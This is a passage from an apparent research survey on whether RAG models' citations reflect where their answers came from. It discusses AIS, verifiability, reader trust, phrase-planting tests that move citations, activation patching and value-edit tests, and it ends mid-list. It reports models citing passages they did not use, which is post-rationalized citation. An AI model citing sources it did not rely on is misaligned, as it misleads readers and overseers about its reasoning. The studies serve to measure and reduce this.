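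*How robust are natural language autoencoders* treats a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe as unlikely to be a true explanation of the computation. It avoids calling the description false because the researchers can't rule out that it is true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction doesn't test faithfulness. They imagine a description claiming both that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the second could be replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without affecting the reconstruction score.

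For contrast, they describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Swapping the feature tests what it does, whereas reconstruction tests only whether a description picks out the right activation. If they are right, the attempt to treat reasoning faithfulness as source support fails even when the source is the model's own activations, because a description can match those activations closely and still be wrong about what they do.

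Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran interventions. In one test, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edit into a change in the activations, and got many more odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice, but think it could represent the task's instructions rather than a belief about the reward. The evidence of influence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

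### One property or two

Two properties might also be related in that improving one improves the other. Sun tested this for two measures of explanations, "contextual" and "parametric" faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness here does not mean keeping to a retrieved passage. Training for contextual faithfulness also improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases. Training for parametric faithfulness improved contextual faithfulness in 24 of 30 cases on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on another. These two measures are closely related, and a similar experiment with source support and reasoning faithfulness would show whether they are too.

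Faithfulness to sources and faithfulness to reasoning share a form, which makes them members of one family but not the same property. The shared form explains why researchers can build a causal test from a textual one, and why a good definition of a faithful citation may include both properties. But the form doesn't specify the evaluator, and the choice of evaluator determines which property the result describes. Worledge and colleagues match different evaluators to different jobs. Fact-checking needs only corroboration, while confirming that a company has removed someone's data from a model needs only evidence about contribution. An auditor who suspects that a model has memorised a document needs both, because the output must match the document word for word and the document must have strongly influenced it. If corroboration and contribution were the same property, the auditor could skip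 one of the tests.

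## The case that support by the source is what readers need

Even if the two properties differ, readers may need only support by the source. Someone who asks a model where Einstein was born can open the cited passage and check whether it names the town the model gave. If it does, the reader has both the answer and the evidence for it, whether the model took the answer from the passage or from memory. On this view, where a claim came from matters little as long as the reader can check it.

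### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this idea into a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s meets it if the system supplies a set of passages P and a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that

According to P, s.

The test applies to what a statement means in context. In their example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and the system names *Wonderwall Music*. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The statement to test is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the statement passes, although the reader has to do the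 subtraction.

To apply the standard, annotators first read only the answer and the preceding conversation, and decide whether they can understand the answer. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because annotators who can see it may use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer. Five people judge each answer and the majority decides. One unsupported detail fails the whole answer, whereas the Ragas score would give partial credit. AIS doesn't cover the quality of the source or the truth of the claim, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

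AIS also doesn't cover provenance. In one of their experiments, they trained two models to answer questions without seeing the relevant document, then had annotators compare the answers with it. Of the answers that annotators could understand, 25.2% passed for the smaller model and 21.8% for the larger. Similar models that did see the document scored 87% to 88%, so scores do depend on whether a model has its source. But the answers that passed without the document can't have come from it, and AIS still accepts them because a reader could check them against it.

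### Explanations that let people check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a similar argument about explanations in general. According to the paper, when an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

Their clearest example is a maze. The system's answer is that a path to the exit exists, and it highlights one. Solving the maze could take a long time, but following the highlighted path is quick, so the person can accept good answers and spend time only on bad ones. This can make the person and the system together more accurate than either alone, even if the system is worse at mazes than the person. However, the check can only confirm that a path exists, not rule one out, because another path may exist even if the highlighted one runs through a wall.

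Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation enabled verification, the person and the system together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the system's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld were classifying published studies, so the known results could have influenced their judgment of which explanations enabled verification.

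They conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct a justification afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they found the answer, but it can still let someone else check the answer. An explanation can also describe the reasoning accurately and be useless for checking the answer. In one of their examples, a film review praises the special effects and the theme before calling the film terrible. A model wrongly rates the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may show exactly what led to the model's rating, but a reader who looked only at them would accept the wrong rating.

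Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also judge explanations by their usefulness. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. But their measure of usefulness is broader than verification: an explanation is valuable if it raises the expected quality of a decision. They prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

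R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Here X is the input, Ŷ is the prediction, Z is the explanation, and R is the best expected score that anyone could achieve with that information. Explanations therefore help people because people can't extract everything from the input on their own. Citations plausibly work the same way. Someone who had already read and understood every retrieved passage would learn nothing more about Einstein from a citation to one of them, but it would save most readers a lot of time.

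This suggests that Fok and Weld's condition is slightly too strict, since an explanation could point readers to useful evidence without settling whether the answer is correct. They partly allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. For example, they expect that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would still help.

Guo and colleagues' medical example somewhat supports the verifiability view. For a model that reads chest X-rays, they calculated how much different explanations could contribute by themselves to a decision about a biopsy. Showing a similar patient was worth more than scoring how much each feature mattered to the prediction. Unlike a similar patient, feature scores are mainly evidence about the model rather than the disease. Both explanations were worth much less than the full information about the patient being diagnosed.

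### Five passages, one of which agrees

An encyclopedia entry that says Einstein was born in Ulm supports that claim equally well whether the model citing it read the entry, remembered the fact or guessed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused* that support is not enough, because citing a passage that agrees with a claim but did not produce it directs the reader to "evidence lacking confirmatory power". That is too strong as a description of the passage itself.

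The argument works better if it is about the citation. Abbas and colleagues say that a model answering from memory selects a citation that agrees with its answer. If agreement is the only criterion, readers can infer from the citation that at least one passage agreed, but not how many disagreed.

Suppose a model remembers that a footbridge opened in 1934. It retrieves five passages, four giving 1932 and one giving 1934. The model answers "1934" and cites the passage that agrees. To see how much the citation supports the answer, assume that 1934 was initially as likely to be right as wrong, and that each passage independently gives 1934 with probability 0.8 if that year is right and 0.2 if it is wrong.

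| What the reader learns | Probability if 1934 is right | Probability if 1934 is wrong | Resulting chance that 1934 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage, chosen without regard to what it says, gives 1934 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| At least one of the five passages gives 1934 | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 1.00 | 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 | 60% |
| Exactly one of the five passages gives 1934 | 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.006 | 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 | 1.5% |

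A reader who sees the citation, and knows that the model searched for a passage that agreed with its answer, should be only 60% confident in the answer, because the model would find a supporting passage for a wrong answer two times in three. Unless the reader recognises the source as unusually reliable, opening the passage adds little, because it only confirms that the citation is genuine. A reader who saw all five passages would conclude that 1934 is almost certainly wrong. Web pages often copy from one another, so real cases would be less extreme.

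Answering from memory doesn't itself weaken the evidence. Suppose the model's memory is right 70% of the time, and it compares its answer with a passage chosen in advance. If they agree, the answer is about 90% likely to be right, because both memory and the passage support it. A model that only repeated the passage would be right 80% of the time. This assumes that the model did not learn the date from the same passage in training. A faithful citation doesn't prevent the problem, because a model could read all five passages, adopt the odd one out and cite it without mentioning the other four.

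The remedy is also compatible with the view that support is what matters. A system could compare its answer with every retrieved passage and report that four of them disagree, even if no one knows where the answer came from. A score that measures only whether some passage supports the claim would not reflect that disagreement.

### When the document changes

Where a model got its answer matters more if the document later changes. Suppose a hospital's guidelines set the maximum dose of a drug at 40 mg, and two models give that answer and cite the guidelines. One took the figure from the guidelines and the other from its training data. If the hospital then lowers the maximum to 20 mg, the first model's answer changes to 20 mg, but the second model still answers 40 mg. One of the main purposes of retrieval is to let people update a system by editing its documents, and the second model defeats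 that purpose.

Abbas and colleagues used edits of this kind to detect when a model answers from memory. They replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. In 35 cases, the model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original value and cited passages that did not contain it.

A defender of the verifiability view can reply that anyone who opened those passages would notice the mismatch. After the edit, the source no longer supports the answer, so a careful reader doesn't need to know where the answer came from. But the hospital needs to know this before the edit, when the source fully supports both models' answers and the hospital can't otherwise tell which one will fail.

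### Whether readers check

This defence depends on readers opening the citations, and they seldom do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. Many searches are too trivial to be worth checking, but people also skip checks when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students checked ChatGPT's references most often, hovering over about 22% and clicking about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study is small, but its result is consistent with Pew's.

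Checking an answer against its source takes effort. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators had training, practice and the source on the screen, but they still averaged 73 seconds per conversational answer and over four minutes per news summary. They often named reading the source as the slowest part. Other readers can't check at all, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* points out that verification matters most to people who rely on AI for information but lack the expertise to assess the documents.

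Citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Some saw answers without citations, some saw relevant citations, and some saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. The study counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as checking it. Checking seems to remove the unearned trust, since answers whose random citations were checked got an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. But participants checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%).

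ChatGPT wrote each answer in this experiment before the researchers used Google to find pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were unfaithful to how the answer was produced. Participants could not tell this, and the citations still raised their trust.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults in which reference links made people trust AI search results more. Invalid or invented links increased trust as much as valid ones. The effect was larger for people with less education, which adds to the concern about readers who can't assess the sources.

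People's choices between answers give mixed evidence on whether readers respond to support. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from search-based systems. In a sample of the conversations, irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.285), though something else about the answers could explain these associations. On questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found that users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people voting on SciArena answers tended to favour those with fewer citations and, separately, those with more diverse citations. Some readers do respond to support, perhaps because they know the subject or have more reason to care.

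Readers who don't check whether sources support an answer would be even less able to check the answer's provenance, so their failure to check doesn't show that they need provenance instead. They may need support checked for them. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, study systems that predict whether the retrieved passages support an answer, so that an application can use another strategy when they don't. This approach still emphasizes source support, but it depends on the accuracy of the automatic check.

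### Useful explanations can be unfaithful

The case for verifiability does not show that a useful explanation accurately describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring reasoning faithfulness from better user performance. If convincing explanations tend to accompany correct answers, users will do better whether or not the explanations describe the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights sensible words only when its answer is right, which would pass a test based on user performance.

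Jacovi and Goldberg mention a trivia study by Feng and Boyd-Graber as an example of evaluating explanations by how well users do. Fok and Weld list trivia work by the same researchers as one of five successes. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Fok and Weld claim only that the explanations helped people answer correctly. A developer who cited the same success as evidence of reasoning faithfulness would be making the mistake Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

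### Where the view holds

Guo and colleagues' framework helps to show where the verifiability view applies, because it focuses on the unknown fact that a decision depends on. If that fact is about the world or a document, such as Einstein's birthplace or a patient's medication, source support is what the reader needs. The view is strongest when there is a single question, the source is trusted, the reader or a reliable checker will consult it, and there is some protection against selective citation.

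Checking an answer against a document can't settle a question about the model itself. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to individual decisions and set aside debugging, audits and legal requirements to explain a decision. A developer who wants to know whether a model will follow next month's guidelines needs to know where its answers come from. A judge who asks whether a postcode affected a reoffending score can't find out by checking the convictions against the case file.

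## How models choose which passage to cite

A RAG system often retrieves several passages that could support the same sentence, and the model must choose which one to cite. A faithful citation points to a passage that the model used. Some researchers have studied this choice by adding a few words to a passage and checking whether the model cites that passage instead. Others have changed the model's internal calculations and checked whether it still cites.

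### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues argue that adding irrelevant material to the prompt should leave a faithful citation alone, as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received five short Wikipedia passages for each. The test has four steps:

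1. The model answers the question and cites its passages.
2. The researchers pick a phrase that carries a citation, such as "Emperor penguin". Most phrases are two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. They add the phrase to a different passage.
4. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

A passage with "Emperor penguin" added to it gives no information about which penguin is the biggest, so Wallat and colleagues treat a citation to it as a sign of post-rationalization.

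When Wallat and colleagues added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. Matching words seem to attract citations mostly when the passage is already on topic. But a relevant passage might have been cited even without the added phrase, and the raw rates don't show how often. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the added text doesn't change where the model gets its answer. Checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

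### Adding a control

Models can change their citations even when the prompt stays the same. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 regenerate 120 answers from identical inputs. Its decision whether to cite a particular document changed in 15% of them.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the planting test with a control. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then took the four consecutive words with the most characters from each cited sentence and added them to the end of another passage.

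In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage from the article on Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

To find out how many such citations the phrase caused, they ran the test with and without it and subtracted:

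Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites the chosen passage when the phrase is present, and the second is the share when the phrase is absent. Khan and Bhuyan also made the model always pick its most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. The table shows their results for Qwen on Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the phrase | What counts as a citation | With the phrase | Without it | Difference (percentage points) |
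|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant but uncited | Citing it for the same claim | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Taken from another question | Citing it for the same claim | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | Citing it anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
| Already cited for another sentence | Citing it for the same claim | 13.0% | 0% | +13.0 |

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is always zero, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. The raw rate is therefore also the attributable rate. Among the three datasets based on Wikipedia, it was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers. "One citation in seven" therefore fits only the first two. The rate was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses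 other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which of these differences explains the low rate.

The third row shows why the control matters. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because the original answer already cited them, so the control rate has to be 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts. The raw rates, 79% to 90% across the four sets of questions, only reflect this selection and aren't evidence of widespread post-rationalization. Subtracting the control gives negative numbers because the model sometimes stopped citing the passage after the change.

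This problem probably doesn't affect Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure, because they looked for citations attached to the same phrase. When Khan and Bhuyan applied a similarly strict rule, planting did move citations in 10.6% to 19.7% of cases, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

Replacing a passage with one from another question might affect citations even without a planted phrase, so this needed a separate control. Without the phrase, the models in the study cited the out-of-place passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

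### Why the two studies' rates differ

Wallat and colleagues report 57% for relevant but uncited passages on Natural Questions, while Khan and Bhuyan report 14.0%. These figures are not directly comparable, because Command R+ is about fifteen times the size of the Qwen model and had special training in citing. The phrases also differed in length and in how the researchers chose them.

The studies also counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues counted only those in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which was 63% to 70% of the total. Khan and Bhuyan counted all of theirs. They found that the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when they had planted nothing, so a recovered phrase shows only that the model repeated itself. Even if none of the excluded answers had cited the altered passage for the original claim, counting every case would reduce Wallat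 and colleagues' 12% to about 9% and the 57% to between 36% and 40%. The filtering therefore can't explain the whole gap.

The citation format may explain some of the rest. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. The Qwen model could give only one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original.

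Khan and Bhuyan also raise a more innocent explanation for the moved citations. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage now contained words from the claim, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. For example, they planted "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a passage about the Joker, where a generous reader might complete the sentence. They did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation. They also always put the phrase at the end, so they can't separate the effect of the words from that of their position.

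### Training on correct answers

Developers increasingly train search agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Khan and Bhuyan asked whether rewarding correct answers also makes citations more faithful. They tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave each the same passages and instructions as the original model. The table gives the attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages, so lower is better.

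| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. The largest improvement was 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but only the difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but could have missed smaller improvements.

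This result is unsurprising given the rewards. *ReSearch* (2025) rewards an agent for how closely its answer's words match a reference answer and for correct formatting, so the agent can earn the full reward while citing the wrong passage.

*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception, because its reward also covered evidence. The agent copied out relevant evidence from its searches, and it received a higher reward if a different model could answer the question from that evidence. This rewards evidence that is sufficient for an answer, whether or not the agent relied on it, so it is closer to a reward for source support. It did not make R-Search's citations harder to move.

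The comparison has limits. The developers trained these agents to search repeatedly, but Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two models' rates are based on somewhat different sets of questions. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, which would have helped isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

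Developers can also reward the citation itself. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by how much the model needs the cited sentences to produce its statement:

Reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

Here r is the statement, E is the set of cited sentences, C is the whole context, and C \ E is the context without the cited sentences. Suppose the statement has probability 0.4 when the model sees only the cited sentences, and 0.1 when it sees only the rest of the context. The reward is then log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4. Citing a sentence that made no difference would usually give a much smaller reward.

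Training with this reward raised a model's average citation score from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100. GPT-4o assigned those scores by comparing statements with the cited text, so they measure source support. The reward comes closer to measuring reasoning faithfulness, but a planting test would show more directly whether the model had stopped following stray words. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test in training, by penalising an agent whenever its citation follows a planted phrase. The agent might then learn only to ignore odd phrases at the ends of passages, so developers would need to check it with a different test.

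### Layout, order and authorship

Formatting also affects which documents a model cites. Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of documents that GPT-5.4 had found in its own searches, where both documents in a pair supported the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once as structured text with headings and lists. They then had the model write its final answer again, with the rest of the conversation unchanged.

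The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average. The total number of citations did not rise, so the document's share grew. The structured version was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once, but that difference could be due to chance.

The order of the documents affected which ones the model cited much less than it first seemed to. The model cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a list of search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, but search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two documents in a pair, the higher position added only 7.9 points, and it added nothing in a second set of pairs.

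Authorship labels can also affect a model's citations. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), adding information about who wrote each document changed citation quality by 3% to 18%. The three models tested favoured documents labelled as human-written.

Checking whether the cited document supports the fact would miss most of the effect of layout, because both documents in each of Selvam and Ghosh's pairs supported it. Selvam and Ghosh say they measure which document the model visibly credits, not which one it relies on, so their results don't prove that the citations were unfaithful. The model may have drawn more on the structured document because it was easier to use, in which case the extra citations were deserved.

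### Inside a small model

Van Dort and Heuss, in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it cites. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short questions with one document at a time. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In a second run, the model gets an irrelevant sentence of the same length and structure instead. The model is instructed to cite the document only if it used it, so its answer should be followed by either an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

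Their method, *activation patching*, copies some of the model's activations from one run into the other. If this changes the model's preference between the bracket and the full stop, the copied activations affect the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss measure the preference by subtracting the model's score for the full stop from its score for the bracket. They call the run with the relevant document "clean" and the other "corrupted", and calculate:

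Score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the preference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If copying one activation into the corrupted run raises its preference to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, because that activation restores half of the difference between the runs.

The model seems to begin by matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and later processing connects it with "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same words in both runs, yet swapping the activation at its "Uganda" between them could restore or break the citation, so the activation seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document.

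Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30% of it. This suggests that several conditions must hold before the model cites.

If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there, its representation of the answer should strongly influence its decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss expected the activation at the answer, "Kampala", to be central, but it was not among the most decisive activations. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a shortcut that runs in parallel with answering.

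Their interventions partly support this. A 20% increase in the strength of the components that favour citation restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected answer accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, where questions require several documents, strengthening the same components also raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. The components that affect citation may therefore not be entirely separate from those that affect the answer.

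The choice of documents also limits the finding about names. The relevant document contained both the name in the question and the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a matching name would be enough on its own. A sentence about Uganda's currency would test that, because it would contain the name but not the answer. The study covers only one small model. Van Dort and Heuss also did not map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't check how far answering and citing overlap.

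Models keep some information from the process of answering. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models a factual question and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. Between the two questions, they edited the cache, where a model stores its results from processing earlier text. Removing or replacing the document's cached results never changed the model's report. But when they inserted cached results for the same question and answer, taken from a run with a different document, the report switched to match that run every time.

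These reports therefore depend on information stored during answering rather than on rereading the document. That information could still be a shallow cue, such as a mark on "Uganda" in the question showing that the document mentions Uganda, which would also be in the cache. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the stored information records which source the model used or only that the document contained suitable evidence. It does seem to have some connection with which source the model uses, since 51% to 85% of answers switched to the other source when they altered the same kind of information while two of the models were answering.

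### Moved citations and the origin of the answer

The planting and patching experiments show what leads a model to cite a passage, but not where its answer came from. In the Heath Ledger case, the moved citation is compatible with two explanations. The model may have taken the name from the Ledger passage both times, in which case only its first citation was faithful. Or it may have remembered the name both times, in which case neither citation was.

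The attributable rate of 14.0% is therefore the share of citations that a planted phrase could move, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. That second share could be lower, because passages don't normally contain planted phrases, or higher, because a model that answers from memory may pick the best supporting passage and keep citing it after a phrase is planted.

A shallow method of choosing citations can also produce faithful ones. Llama might take "Kampala" from the document and then cite the document only because it mentions Uganda. The document would still support the answer and have influenced it, which is all that Wallat and colleagues' definition requires. But Llama would cite the same document if it had remembered the answer instead, and that citation would be unfaithful.

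Finding the source of an answer requires a different experiment. Abbas and colleagues, for example, edited facts in the retrieved passages. The four largest of their six models attached citations to 93% to 98% of the claims that came from the passages and to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory.

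## Whether the answer came from the passages or from memory

The edits that Abbas and colleagues made to the retrieved passages test where the answer itself came from, which Khan and Bhuyan's planted phrases do not. If the answer changes to match an edit, the model relied on the passages. If the model still gives the original fact, which is no longer in the prompt, that fact must have come from its memory.

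### Replacing a value

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers pick a value, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. They replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including the titles.
4. The model answers again, and they check which value it gives.

They leave out cases in which the value also appears in the question, since the model could read it there.

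Abbas and colleagues changed the release year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952 in the passages. When asked who plays Snowman in the film, Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed and cited three of the passages, but still gave the year as 1977. The year counts as a claim from memory. When they changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which counts as a claim from the passages even though it is false.

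The label covers only the value that the researchers changed. In the film example, the year came from memory, but the model may have taken the answer, Jerry Reed, from the passages.

### How often the answer came from memory

Abbas and colleagues asked each of six models 800 questions. The table leaves out answers that gave neither the true nor the false value, which made up 19% to 24% of cases.

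| Model | Claims from memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate of reliance on memory mostly rose with model size. Family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B's rate was almost twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model and higher than that of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

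The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the value. By default, they moved years by 18 to 40. Moving them by only 2 to 5 lowered the rate to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, while moving them by 120 to 200 raised it to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, and it may have taken the true date from the unedited passages. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest edits probably come closest to measuring where the original answer came from.

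The rate also varied with the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% when the prompt contained no example answers and 12.6% when it contained four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

An early version of the test overstated how often models answered from memory because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that read "2016" in the title would then count as answering from memory. Abbas and colleagues found the mistake when human annotators disagreed with the automatic labels. Correcting it lowered the measured rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

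Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the edits. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that date but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be a mistake. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, it gave both the false value and the true one and disputed the source. The other five models did this six times in total. These answers count as coming from the passages because they adopt the false value. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. But these answers don't really fit either category, since the model used both its memory and the passages and showed the reader that they disagreed.

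### Larger models

The Qwen results suggest that even larger models would rely more on memory, but Abbas and colleagues tested nothing above 14 billion parameters. The trend does not simply continue in results from larger models.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five larger models a sentence that contradicted a fact, such as a false name for a film's director. Across 450 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. This is partly because the models didn't know some of the answers. Without the sentence, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 only 62%. But on the third of the questions with the best-known subjects, both models still followed the sentence 98.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for Llama 4 Maverick.

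Small changes to the set-up had large effects. If the models had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence in only about 71% of cases on the best-known subjects. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the document at rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.5 to 71% for DeepSeek V3.

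*Memory vs. Context?* found a similar sensitivity in 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but rewording the question could change a single model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. A measured rate of answering from memory therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and developers can't assume it will be the same in their own system.

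Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. *MemoReason* replaced the names, dates and numbers in whole documents with invented ones. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to those questions repeated the real-world answer. Models are less likely to recall the original in this test than in Abbas and colleagues', because a document about an invented space programme is a weaker reminder of Apollo than an article about Apollo with one wrong date. The loss of accuracy still suggests that familiarity helps models reason about a document, even when the answer comes from the text.

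### Detecting memory without an edit

Editing the passages and asking again would be slow for a system in daily use, so Abbas and colleagues used the same claims and labels to compare ten other ways to identify claims that came from memory. The table shows four of these methods. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
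|---|---|
| Whether a retrieved passage entails the claim | 0.51 |
| How much less likely the claim becomes when one passage is removed | 0.61 |
| How much the whole sentence's likelihood depends on having the passages | 0.70 |
| How much the model's uncertainty at the disputed value depends on having the passages | 0.79 |

They also tested a more elaborate deletion method, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, designed to find the parts of a prompt that led a model to make a statement. It works as follows:

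1. Split the context into d parts, usually sentences.
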